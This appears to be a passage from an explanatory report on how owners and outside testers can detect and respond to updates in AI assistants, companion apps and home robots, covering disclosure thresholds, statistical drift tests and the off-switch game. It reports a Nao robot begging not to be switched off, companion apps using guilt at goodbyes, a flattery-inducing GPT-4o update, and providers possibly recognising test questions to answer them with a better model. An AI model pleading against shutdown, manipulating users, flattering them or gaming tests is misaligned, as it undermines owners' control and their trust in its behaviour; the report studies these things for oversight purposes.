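Replika's new filter would have activated the component trigger, and probably the capability trigger too, because the companion began refusing things it used to do. The instruction that shortened Claude's answers would also have activated the component trigger, even though Anthropic's first tests found no harm. The component trigger is the hardest of the three to miss by accident because it needs no measurement.

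The update that made GPT-4o more flattering is a harder case because OpenAI had changed the model itself. The drift trigger would have caught it only if the fixed prompts revealed flattery, which none of OpenAI's approval tests measured. None of the triggers would reliably catch changes in a robot that learns separately in each home, because tests on the maker's own copy would not show what the other robots had learned.

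Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. They leave open which behaviors matter and how much drift is too much. They warn that providers could tune their models to the fixed tests while other behavior changes, and suggest rotating the tests or letting outsiders run secret ones. The terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, so the researchers want legal protection for tests done in good faith and in the public interest.

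The triggers would mainly produce evaluations, documentation and logs. If a provider edited its system prompt weekly, the component trigger alone would add about 50 entries a year, and someone would still have to decide which ones owners need to see.

### Telling people only about changes above a threshold

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that disclosing every update would overwhelm people with irrelevant details, while disclosing nothing would leave them relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect. Stopping updates would let the system's performance decline as the world changed. They conclude that a provider should disclose an update once its effects pass a threshold.

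The provider first chooses what to measure, such as accuracy, robustness and how well human oversight works. The measurements at time t form a list, m(t). If they fall so far that the system drops to a lower level of trustworthiness, the provider must take stronger action, such as restoring the old version. For smaller changes, the rule is:

disclose the update if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here t₀ is the time the system went into use, tᵢ is the time of the update, Δ measures the distance between the two lists, and ε is the threshold. A simple way to calculate the distance is to add up the differences, ignoring their signs.

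Suppose a speaker initially handles 99% of timer requests, 92% of music requests and 70% of requests with foreign names. Three updates change these figures as follows:

| Version | Timers | Music | Foreign names | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 92 | 70 | 0 |
| Update 1 | 99 | 91 | 72 | 3 |
| Update 2 | 99 | 90 | 74 | 6 |
| Update 3 | 98 | 90 | 76 | 9 |

With a threshold of 8, the maker would have to tell owners about the third update. A rule that compared each version with the one before would never require a notice, because each update differs from the last by only 3 points. Measuring from a fixed starting point catches small changes that slowly add up, which owners are bad at noticing.

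The fixed starting point also creates two problems. If the maker restored the original version after the third update, the distance would fall to zero and the rule would not require a notice, although owners would experience another change. If the maker kept the speaker near its new state, every later update would require a notice, however small. Measuring from the latest disclosed version would solve both problems in this example. But an owner who bought her speaker after the second update would still have a different idea of normal from someone who had owned one from the start.

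Choosing the threshold is harder. Ferrario and Hatherley acknowledge that no single method determines the right measurements or limits, and that providers have to justify them case by case. They allow a provider to give losses more weight than gains. If each lost point in the speaker example counted three times, the second update would already score 10 and require a notice. The maker's choice of weights could therefore determine whether owners are told about an update, even if the threshold stayed the same.

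Their medical example shows why the choice of measurements matters. A hospital uses AI to help decide where to treat stroke patients. After new software on the brain scanners alters the images, the provider retrains the system. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. If the provider measured only overall accuracy, the distance might stay below the threshold and the doctors would not be told. The rule works only if the provider also tracks recommendations for different groups of patients.

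The same difficulty would arise at home. A change of one percentage point in how often a device mishandles music requests hardly matters, but a robot that becomes one percentage point more likely to misjudge a staircase could seriously injure someone. A threshold based on what owners would notice anyway would also leave out the changes they most need to be told about, such as a rare dangerous action or a microphone that has become active. A low threshold for changes that affect safety or privacy, and a higher one for changes in convenience, would make more sense.

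For the stroke system, Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short message on the doctors' screens giving the date of the update and warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. Doctors could open a summary of the differences, and auditors would get the full record. If the provider decided that an update was below the threshold, it would have to document that decision so others could review it.

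A household has no auditor to do this. The owner could use the short message and perhaps the summary, but a regulator, consumer group or independent tester would have to examine the full record and check whether the maker's threshold was reasonable.

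## Automated tests that could warn an owner

An outside tester doesn't always need the maker's records. Researchers have developed software that repeatedly sends the same requests to a hosted language model and compares the answers. It is mainly for programmers who pay for a model and want to know whether they are still getting the same one.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An early comparison became famous because many users already suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to two labeled snapshots of GPT-4, from March and June. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Over the same period, GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

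The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that such results show changed behavior, not lost capability. All 500 test numbers in the first version of the study were prime. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". Because the original test used only primes, this change in guessing looked like a collapse in ability.

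The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version that includes composites, so the drop remained after this correction. But the revised test's composites were easier than the critics', which excluded numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5.

Another result in the revised study supports the critics. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, which the March snapshot did and the June snapshot mostly did not. Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%, so most of the gap seen with the instruction came from whether the model wrote out its reasoning. The critique acknowledges that this explanation did little to help people whose usual prompts had stopped working. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that GPT-4 might have become worse at some tasks, according to Scientific American's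 *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Most requests to an assistant have no single right answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore developed a test that only asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses fixed prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
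2. The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt, and later collects ten more. Each answer has up to 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. It averages these counts within the old answers, within the new answers and between the two sets, and calculates a distance:

D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

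Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old answer and a new one match at only 10. Then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

To find out whether 4 is more than chance would produce, the software mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two piles and calculates D again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 4 or more, the test reports a change, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

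In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or given a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The researchers then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 of the services gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published.

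A false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for a test that runs often. If the model never changed, a weekly test would still raise two or three false alarms a year, and an hourly test would raise more than 400.

The test can also miss small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that the test detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often hardly more than the 5% expected from false alarms. They also trained programs to distinguish a compressed model's text from the original's. Such programs can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, but they were right only 49% to 52% of the time on this task. An owner who reads a few answers is unlikely to do better.

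### Tests that cost a few dollars a year

Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every candidate. Some services let programmers see the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and tracked the probabilities for the first token of the reply. At GPT-4.1's price, sending this request every hour costs about 14 cents a year.

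In trials on models with known changes, the method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change. Only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace provided the probabilities the method needs.

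*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's answers. It finds prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so a prompt that used to produce either token now always produces the same one. Each check uses five such prompts and collects three one-token answers to each. The method gives a changed model a higher change score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that reads only answers cost $67 a year and was slightly less accurate.

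Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. In one case, a public changelog confirmed that the provider had replaced a Mistral model with a larger one.

These tests can detect a single step of further training, which is more sensitivity than most owners need. They may also react to new hardware or software on the servers. An app that forwarded every alarm would mostly alert owners to changes they would never notice.

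### Measuring a particular trait

An owner is more likely to care whether her assistant has become more flattering or more willing to give dangerous advice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests traits such as self-interest with 30 questions, each in six wordings, and uses another AI to classify the answers. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance. He then tests models he trained on different shares of harmful medical advice.

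With these 180 prompts, the test can reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run, an overall score for seven traits did not change even though two of them clearly shifted.

One small model that reasons before answering gave nearly normal answers until 90% of the advice it was trained on was harmful. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A maker could therefore test an assistant with reasoning on, find nothing wrong, and then expose a problem by reducing the reasoning to speed up replies. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's reasoning for speed in March 2026, although nobody has linked that change to harmful advice.

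### A new model that picks up the old one's style

All these tests compare new answers with a stored reference, but this comparison becomes unreliable in long conversations. Text classifiers can usually recognize a model by its "fingerprint", meaning its typical wording and formatting. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) showed that when a different model took over a conversation after four turns, it began to imitate the style of the earlier turns.

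When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet partway through a conversation, a classifier based on short sequences of words and letters detected it 45% of the time, compared with 87% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. A stronger classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% for the same pair, and from 87% to 54% when the substitute was Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet. Imitation of the replaced model was still measurable six turns after the switch.

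Tian tested software rather than people, but if people are misled in the same way, a companion app's users may be slow to notice that a new model has continued an old conversation.

A long conversation history can also make an unchanged model look different. When Tian compared answers from long conversations with answers from new ones, the equality test wrongly reported a change for all nine models, in 55% to 100% of repetitions. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma usually gave 3 in a new conversation but 7 in a long one. Stored memories probably cause similar false alarms, because they also add text to the model's input.

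Tian sends the same conversation history to the genuine model and checks whether the suspect reply stands out among the genuine model's answers. After four replies, this test caught 81% of substitutes, with false alarms in 5.6% of conversations where the model had not been substituted. Owners can rarely run this test because they can no longer query the old version after an update.

### A monthly check with twenty requests

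Owners of speakers and chat apps usually can't see a model's probabilities or turn off its randomness, but they can still use the basic method. An owner could try 20 requests several times each and write down the usual response to each one. On the first of every month, she would repeat the requests and count the responses that differ in substance, such as a different fact, a different action or a refusal, ignoring differences in wording.

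Some responses will differ even if nothing has changed. Kaplan notes that in Chen and colleagues' work, the same version of a model disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At 7%, the owner should expect one or two different responses a month. If she suspects a change only when at least four differ, her false-alarm rate is:

1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.07^k × 0.93^(20−k) ≈ 4.7%, with k running from 0 to 3

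Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 20. The same formula shows how large a change she could catch:

| Chance that each response differs | Chance that at least four of 20 differ |
|---|---|
| 7% (no change) | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 26% | 80% |
| 40% | 98% |

She can therefore count on noticing an update only if it changes about a quarter or more of the responses. Even so, she has a 44% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without changes.

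She can do much better by repeating a request two more times whenever it gets an unusual response. If each response has a 7% chance of being unusual, a working request will get three unusual responses in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. For all 20 requests together, the false-alarm rate is 0.7% a month. She will now find out if an update completely breaks one task on her list. Some requests vary more than others, so she should replace the unstable ones before relying on the list.

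The owner's list of tests should mostly cover things the household depends on. She could add a request that the assistant normally refuses, and a false claim that she defends to see whether the assistant agrees just to please her. She should not rely on asking the product whether it has changed, because its answers about itself can be wrong. In Tian's tests, DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

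If the product allows it, she can also run the list with memory off, to see whether stored memories explain a difference.

For an assistant that controls lamps or locks, its actions matter more than its words. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the equality test to the tools an AI agent chooses. It counts two responses as matching only if the agent received the same type of request and chose the same option. An owner could say "It's dark in here" and note whether the speaker turns on a lamp or just replies.

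### Testing a robot

Testing a robot takes much longer than testing a chatbot because each test is a physical task. Collecting 250 answers from a chatbot takes minutes, but a robot vacuum that needs half an hour to clean a room would take 125 hours to clean it 250 times. The furniture, lighting and starting battery charge would also have to be the same for every run.

A short task is more practical. An owner could send the robot out and back to its dock 20 times, which takes an hour at three minutes per trip. If it normally fails 5% of the time and she suspects a change after four or more failures, her false-alarm rate is 1.6%. But the failure rate would have to rise to about 26% for her to have an 80% chance of catching the decline.

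Measuring a distance provides more information than recording success or failure. Suppose the robot normally passes a fixed box at an average of 10 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, and an update increases the average to 13. About seven runs before the update and seven after would give the owner an 80% chance of detecting this change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The owner would still learn only how the robot behaves around that box, not around a child or a cat.

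### Who could run the tests

Only the owner can easily test her device with its saved memories and settings, in the rooms where she uses it. But she has to prepare before the device changes, and few people will repeat 20 requests every month. An app could send these requests to a chat assistant, or play the same recorded commands to a speaker when the house is quiet. It would need access to the owner's account or microphone, which could put her privacy at risk.

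A consumer group could pool its members' results. If 50 members each ran the same 20 requests, their 1,000 responses could reveal a rise in unusual responses from 7% to about 9%. Members would test more of the device's behavior if they used different lists, since an update may not affect any of the original 20 requests. For the same reason, Chauvin and colleagues got better results from ten answers to each of five prompts than from 50 answers to one. The group would miss changes that depend on what a device has learned in one home. It might also have to deal with the contract terms on outside testing that Abraham and Bucknall examined.

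A company could also cheat by recognizing the tests and answering them with a better model. A simple program in Tian's study recognized 98% of familiar types of test question while wrongly flagging 1% of real requests. It flagged none of the 320 ordinary conversation turns used in Tian's own method. Everyday household requests make good test questions because they look like normal use.

The maker can run the old and new versions on the same history and thousands of the same requests, so it has by far the best chance of detecting a small change. It must still test for the right thing, and OpenAI failed to test GPT-4o for flattery. Owners benefit only if the maker also publishes the results.

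### Public trackers

Some websites publish regular test results that anyone can read. On 8 November 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* page listed 25 models, each with separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use. None of the 75 detectors had signalled a decline. A detector needs ten days of data and reacts only to a sustained decline, which reduces false alarms but makes brief faults easier to miss.

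Zero alarms are hard to interpret without knowing how many real declines the detectors catch. The site could measure this by secretly replacing a model with a slightly worse one, much as Kaplan used models with known changes. Notebookcheck earlier reported an alert that Gemini 2.5 Flash was 44% below its baseline, which could have been caused by a real decline, an outage or a few bad runs.

Small declines take a long time to confirm. In the Hacker News post *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 pointed to a MarginLab tracker that showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. Suppose such a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the model solves half of them. One day's score could easily be off by 14 percentage points. Comparing two months, with 1,500 tasks each, would be just enough to distinguish a 4-point drop from chance.

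These trackers are most useful to programmers. AI Stupid Level tests models through the interfaces companies sell to developers, but a chat app may use a different snapshot, system prompt or filter. A model can also become more flattering without its coding score falling. No comparable public tracker seems to exist for smart speakers, companion apps or home robots.

Cost is one obstacle. According to Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 paper, a project called Daily-Bench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That would be about $1,800 a year, which is a lot for a volunteer but affordable for a large consumer group.

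## Why owners switch a device off

Detecting a change protects an owner only if somebody acts on it. The most drastic response is to switch the device off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as one of the main tools against a misbehaving AI. But some owners keep using products they know to be faulty, and people stop using robots, speakers and companion apps for many reasons other than noticing a change for the worse.

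### What the off-switch game assumes

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. In their model, a robot meant to do what is best for a person is considering an action but is unsure whether she would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives her a chance to switch it off.

Suppose a robot's action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If she always stops harmful actions and always allows good ones, waiting for her decision is worth 6 points on average, because she gets all the gains and none of the losses. The robot then does best by leaving the off switch alone.

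This result depends on how good her decisions are. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 point, which is less than going ahead. Her decision would then give no more information about whether the action was harmful than a lightning strike that happened to shut the robot down. In this example, waiting is better than going ahead only if she is right more than 60% of the time, about good and bad actions alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and consider it irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

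*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to people who make mistakes, and proves that a robot dealing with such a person will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what that person wants.

The game's assumption about people also applies to the owner of a robot vacuum, even though the vacuum does not make this calculation. Switching it off protects her only if she is more likely to do so when it is harmful than when it is not. Even then, false alarms deprive her of a device that is working well. The owner in the earlier example caught 3 real changes in 100 weeks and raised 19 false alarms. If every real change were harmful for a week, and she switched the device off for a week at each suspicion, she would avoid 3 harmful weeks but lose 19 good ones. She would be better off only if the harm from a bad week were more than about six times the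 benefit of a good one. That is plausible for a robot that might knock someone down the stairs, but not for a speaker that has started playing the wrong songs.

### Why home robots fall out of use

In the best-known study of why people give up home robots, *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to find out why some people refused or abandoned them. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to start using it, and useful for them to continue. According to a summary in *Machine Learning and Social Robotics for Detecting Early Signs of Dementia* (2017), people stopped mainly because they did not enjoy the robot or did not find it useful, whatever their age.

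The robot was Karotz, an internet-connected rabbit that read out news and weather reports and spoke random phrases. The same researchers' second paper on the project, *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017), draws on earlier work to describe what happens when people keep a device. It becomes part of their routine, and they notice it only when it has their full attention. They also become more willing to ignore its shortcomings. If this is right, an owner who has kept a robot for years may know its habits well and still not react to a moderate decline.

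Children can lose interest much faster. The University of Amsterdam (2022) describes a study by Chiara de Jong, who gave 321 children aged eight and nine a small toy robot called Cozmo to use at home for eight weeks. Nearly 30% used it consistently. Most of the others stopped after two weeks or used it only every few weeks. The main explanations were a lack of motivation and competition from other toys and devices, rather than the robot falling short of expectations.

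Many people stop using a device anyway, so a maker can learn little from one more person stopping. Suppose 70% of children would abandon a toy within eight weeks, and a harmful update raised this to 75%. Only about one in 15 of the children who stopped would have done so because of the update.

Lee, Yun and Park (2024), in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, counted people's reasons. They gave 41 older adults a Hyodol, a soft talking doll that reminds its owner to eat and take medicine. Six returned it within a week, four of them because they were too busy. After four months, 11 of the remaining 35 gave it back, although they could have kept it for free. They could name several reasons:

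| Reason for returning the doll after four months | People (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Its sounds bothered them | 5 |
| They disliked its recorded messages | 4 |
| They thought it would suit someone else better | 4 |
| Poor health kept them from interacting with it | 3 |
| It was difficult to maintain | 2 |
| It lacked content relevant to immigrants | 2 |
| They were too busy | 1 |
| It malfunctioned | 1 |

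Nobody cited privacy or a change in the doll's behavior, but Hyodol spoke from a stock of recorded lines, so its conversation could hardly change. One woman returned it after growing tired of hearing the same lines. She said, "I adored Hyodol at the beginning. But it repeats the same words."

The Hyodol doll sometimes gave wrong information about the season or the weather, but some users who noticed appeared to forgive the errors. Users who kept the doll found it only slightly easier to use than those who returned it, but rated its warmth and competence much higher, at 4.6 out of 5 compared with 3.2.

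*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes five women in their late eighties who used a different companion robot. They and their caregivers often noted slow, repetitive or off-topic replies, yet four of the five wanted to keep using the robot. They valued simple things, such as being greeted or hearing the date. An owner may similarly put up with worse conversation if the part she cares about still works.

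People can also stop using a robot they would like to keep. In *Co-STAR* (2026), nine people had a robot in their homes for a week. It offered mental exercises designed for people with dementia. They completed 31 sessions, about half the number planned. One participant, Esther, had trouble with the swipe that unlocked the robot's tablet, but she was among the four who asked to keep the robot longer. A maker looking at her usage records might think she had lost interest.

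These studies show that people stop using robots for many reasons unrelated to changes in the robot. However, the studies did not test how people respond to an update, and most of the robots were simpler than current products.

### Giving up one task at a time

Smart speaker owners often keep the device but stop using it for some tasks. *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023) identifies four causes of non-use: voice commands were inefficient, the speaker couldn't handle complex tasks, its functions were hard to discover, and people misunderstood how it worked. Eleven of 15 users described frustration with even simple tasks. One tried to play Spotify through Alexa and went back to a phone.

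People can react this way without concluding that the product has changed, as Mohanty and colleagues' participants did when the face-recognition model switched. If an update made a speaker worse at playing music, its owner might use it less for music without suspecting that the update was the reason.

Privacy concerns can also lead owners to take partial measures, such as the three in the title of *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speaker users in Saudi homes. One participant used the speaker to cool a room in advance, and several others used theirs to control lights, televisions or air conditioning. Owners lose more by unplugging a speaker that controls more of the home.

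A maker could test whether noticing a change makes people stop using a device. It could send an update to a random half of its customers, record who stopped using the device, and ask both halves whether their device had changed. If 2% normally stopped in a month and the update raised this to 3%, about 3,000 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If more people stopped after the update but no more reported a change, noticing probably wasn't why they stopped.

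### A robot that pleads to stay on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that might disable its off switch. A robot can also influence the person about to press the switch. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this with 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao responded that it was scared and begged them not to switch it off.

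Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. Among those who tried to switch it off, the plea raised the average hesitation from 4.7 to 10 seconds. Some of the people who left the robot on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious, surprised or afraid of doing something wrong.

People hesitated longest when Nao had been businesslike before the plea, 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds when it had been chatty and told jokes. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of a machine focused on its task. If so, a sudden change in a robot's behavior may make people hesitate to switch it off. But the times in the businesslike group varied widely, so a few very slow people could account for much of the difference.

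Such a plea is a safety problem because a harmful robot could make it as easily as a harmless one. It makes people less likely to switch off either robot, without helping them tell the two apart. In signal detection terms, it raises their criterion but not their sensitivity (d′).

Horstmann and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had made agreeable and intelligent suggestions during a game. An update that makes a companion more flattering might therefore make its owner more reluctant to switch it off, although the experiment did not involve an update.

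Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help, even though the experimenter had explained the off button beforehand. An owner who has never practiced switching off her robot could have the same trouble in an emergency.

The participants had known the robot for ten minutes and did not own it. On average, they rated the experimenter's remark as roughly halfway between a request and a free choice. An owner at home has no experimenter suggesting that she switch the robot off, but she has more reason to care whether it is safe.

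### Companions that respond to a goodbye

Some companion apps already make emotional appeals when people try to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps, including Replika and Character.AI, by having an AI model play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One example is "You're leaving already?"

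In experiments with 3,300 US adults, replies like these increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People usually write little after that point, so the increase may amount to only a few messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect.

The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. An app that uses them could therefore prolong a conversation but later lose the customer. This is evidence that a companion's behavior can make people want to leave, but the experiments compared different replies, not the same companion before and after an update. They also measured whether people intended to leave, not whether they later deleted an app.

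These appeals work only if the user says goodbye instead of just closing the app. In three sets of real conversations with chatbots, people said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the most active ones in some of the data. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to receive an appeal.

Attachment may hold back the same users even without an appeal. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users, who reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The researchers recruited them from Reddit forums about the app, so these users were probably more attached than most. People like them may be among the first to notice that a companion has changed, but they would also lose the most by leaving it.

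### When the decision starts with someone else

An owner can have a good reason to switch a device off without having noticed anything herself. A rare dangerous fault like the one described earlier will probably cause incidents elsewhere long before it shows up in her own robot, and reports of those incidents are good evidence for switching hers off. The off-switch game requires her decision to reflect what the machine is doing, but she does not have to observe it herself.

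News and outside tests help an owner only if she hears about them and they apply to her device. After testers reported dangerous replies from the talking bear Kumma, its maker stopped selling it, but ending sales does not by itself switch off the bears that children already have. In a recall, owners are also asked to stop using the product or return it, but an owner may never hear about the recall. If the fault came from an update, she also may not know whether her device has received it.

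In a family, one person may notice the change and another may decide what to do about it. The gaming site TheGamer repeated a Reddit user's account of the 2023 Replika update. The user had got the app for their non-verbal autistic daughter, with filters already in place. The daughter noticed that the companion behaved differently, and the parent took the app away because the girl missed "her friend" too much. In this single secondhand account, noticing the change did lead to a switch-off, but the parent acted because the child was distressed, not because they judged that the app had become dangerous.

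Sometimes the maker ends the service, and the owner has no decision to make. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected, 11 were withdrawals, eight of a whole service and three of a particular model or character. Six were for commercial reasons, five were for safety or regulatory reasons, and one was part of technical development, with one withdrawal counted under two reasons. Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, shut down after a funding round collapsed. The fact that a device has stopped working is therefore weak evidence that it had become unsafe.

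A maker can also cut off only some of its users. According to Do and colleagues, Character.AI came under pressure in the courts and from regulators after a 14-year-old who used the app died by suicide. In October 2025, the company said that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by late November, and it first limited them to two hours a day. These teenagers lost access whether or not they had noticed anything wrong.

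How a service ends affects how people react to losing it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended. A warning also gives owners time to save what they want to keep.

### Pausing, going back or moving elsewhere

Owners who suspect a harmful change do not have to choose between keeping the device running and getting rid of it. What else they can do depends on the product:

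| Response | Where it is possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off one function | Matic owners can turn off voice control, which also turns off the microphones | Other changes to the robot remain |
| Pause the device | Owners can mute or unplug a speaker | The maker can change its servers in the meantime |
| Return to the old version | Amazon let users leave Alexa+ by voice; Replika let earlier users go back | The maker decides who can return, and Google offers no way back from Gemini for Home |
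| Move to a rival | ChatGPT users rebuilt companions on other companies' models | The new companion may be only similar |
| Stop for good | Owners can stop using any of these products | They lose its useful functions, and resetting an aibo also erases its memories |

Switching to a rival is easiest when the owner mainly wants to keep a style of conversation she can describe. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, many of the 58 users Banks studied experienced it as a death, and people tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. The owner of a robot vacuum, by contrast, has to buy another machine. In the European Union, the user of an app or online service may also be able to end the contract free of charge after certain changes.

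Switching the device off for good makes it harder for the owner to find out whether her suspicion was right. She sees no further behavior, so she can't tell whether the problem was temporary or was caused by an update or something in her home. She may also miss a repair. Going back to the old version lets her compare the two. If the problem disappears, she can try the new version again, where the maker allows it, and see whether the problem returns.

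Being able to return to the old version also makes it reasonable to act on a weaker suspicion. Take again the owner with 3 correct suspicions and 19 false alarms, and suppose the old version is 90% as useful as the new one when the new one works properly. If she goes back for a week at each suspicion, she loses a tenth of a week's use to each false alarm, or 1.9 weeks' use in total. In the 3 weeks when the new version has gone wrong, she gets 2.7 weeks' use from the old one. She gains overall even if the faulty version would have been useless but harmless, whereas switching off at every suspicion was worthwhile only when the harm was severe.

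Makers have some good reasons not to keep every old version available, since old versions may lack security fixes and running several models costs money. They could let owners go back to the previous version for only a few weeks after each major update, and keep supplying security fixes separately. That would give most owners time to try the new version on the tasks they care about. It would not be long enough to notice drift, which has no previous version to go back to anyway.
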